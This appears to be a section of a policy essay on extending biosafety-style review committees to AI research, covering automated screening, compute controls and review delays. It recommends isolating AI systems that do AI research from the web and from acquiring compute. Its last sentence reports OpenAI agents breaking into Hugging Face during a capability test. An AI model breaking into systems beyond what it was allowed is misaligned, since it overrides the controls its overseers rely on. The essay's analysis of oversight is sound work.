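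In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose using AI for some of the reviewing. Automated checks would handle low-risk studies that follow a standard template, and human committees would review harder cases. A separate AI system would examine DNA orders and predict what each sequence might do, instead of only comparing it with known pathogens. The group acknowledges that someone could design a sequence to fool the checker, and that desktop DNA printers might let people avoid central laboratories.

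These proposals agree most about physical experiments, where the older biological rules also work best. A robot needs materials and time, and someone can lock the lab. An AI system that does AI research is a harder case, because its experiment may be another piece of software. For such experiments, Tomašev's group recommends strict isolation, with no web access and no way for the system to acquire more computing by itself.

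### Objections to reviewing AI research

Software is easy to copy, so a review in one country or company may achieve little once a model is public elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues agree that algorithms and data are easy to copy, and conclude that governments should control computing power instead, since advanced AI needs a lot of it. Such controls are better at preventing people from training a dangerous model than from using a stolen one, because running a model takes much less computing power. They will also become less effective as smaller models catch up with larger ones. The ease of copying is a strong argument against relying on recalls after release and a reason to review models earlier.

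Another problem is that an AI developer may run more experiments in a week than a biosafety committee sees in a year. Advocates reply that most don't need committee review, just as NIH came to exempt most recombinant-DNA experiments. Suppose a company runs 50,000 experiments a year, of which 50 are dangerous. If an automated check catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, people will have to read about 1,040 proposals a year, or 20 a week. Reviewers could manage that, but the check would still miss five dangerous experiments. About 96 per cent of the flagged proposals would also be harmless, so reviewers may get used to approving them.

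Private money pays for most frontier AI, so the usual American method of attaching conditions to grants won't work. Review is still possible by law, since Britain's laws on modified microbes bind companies as well as universities. Bloomfield and colleagues think Congress should make their data rules apply to all scientists for the same reason. If Congress is slow, they would let an agency such as NIH write a first version, as NIH did for recombinant DNA. That stopgap would do less for AI, because no agency pays for enough of the research.

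The shortage of outside experts is harder to fix. Governments can train evaluators and pay them well, but this takes years. Mixed panels would help in the meantime, since some useful questions need no expertise in AI. But Bloomfield and colleagues complain that IRB members regularly have to judge studies far outside their expertise, so a panel made up mainly of people without AI expertise would be a mistake.

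Finally, review might slow safety research more than the work it is supposed to make safer. The investigator in the example has to write "deception" on her form, while a company can describe a more powerful model as a general improvement. A three-month review would make a two-month study take two and a half times as long, but would add only a third to a nine-month project. NIH's suspensions in biology are a warning, because they caught antibody studies that involved no work with a pathogen. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in AI.

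Short deadlines, exemptions for small models, and the same review for the largest commercial runs would all reduce the delay. An exemption for anything labelled safety research would go too far, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test of how dangerous they were.
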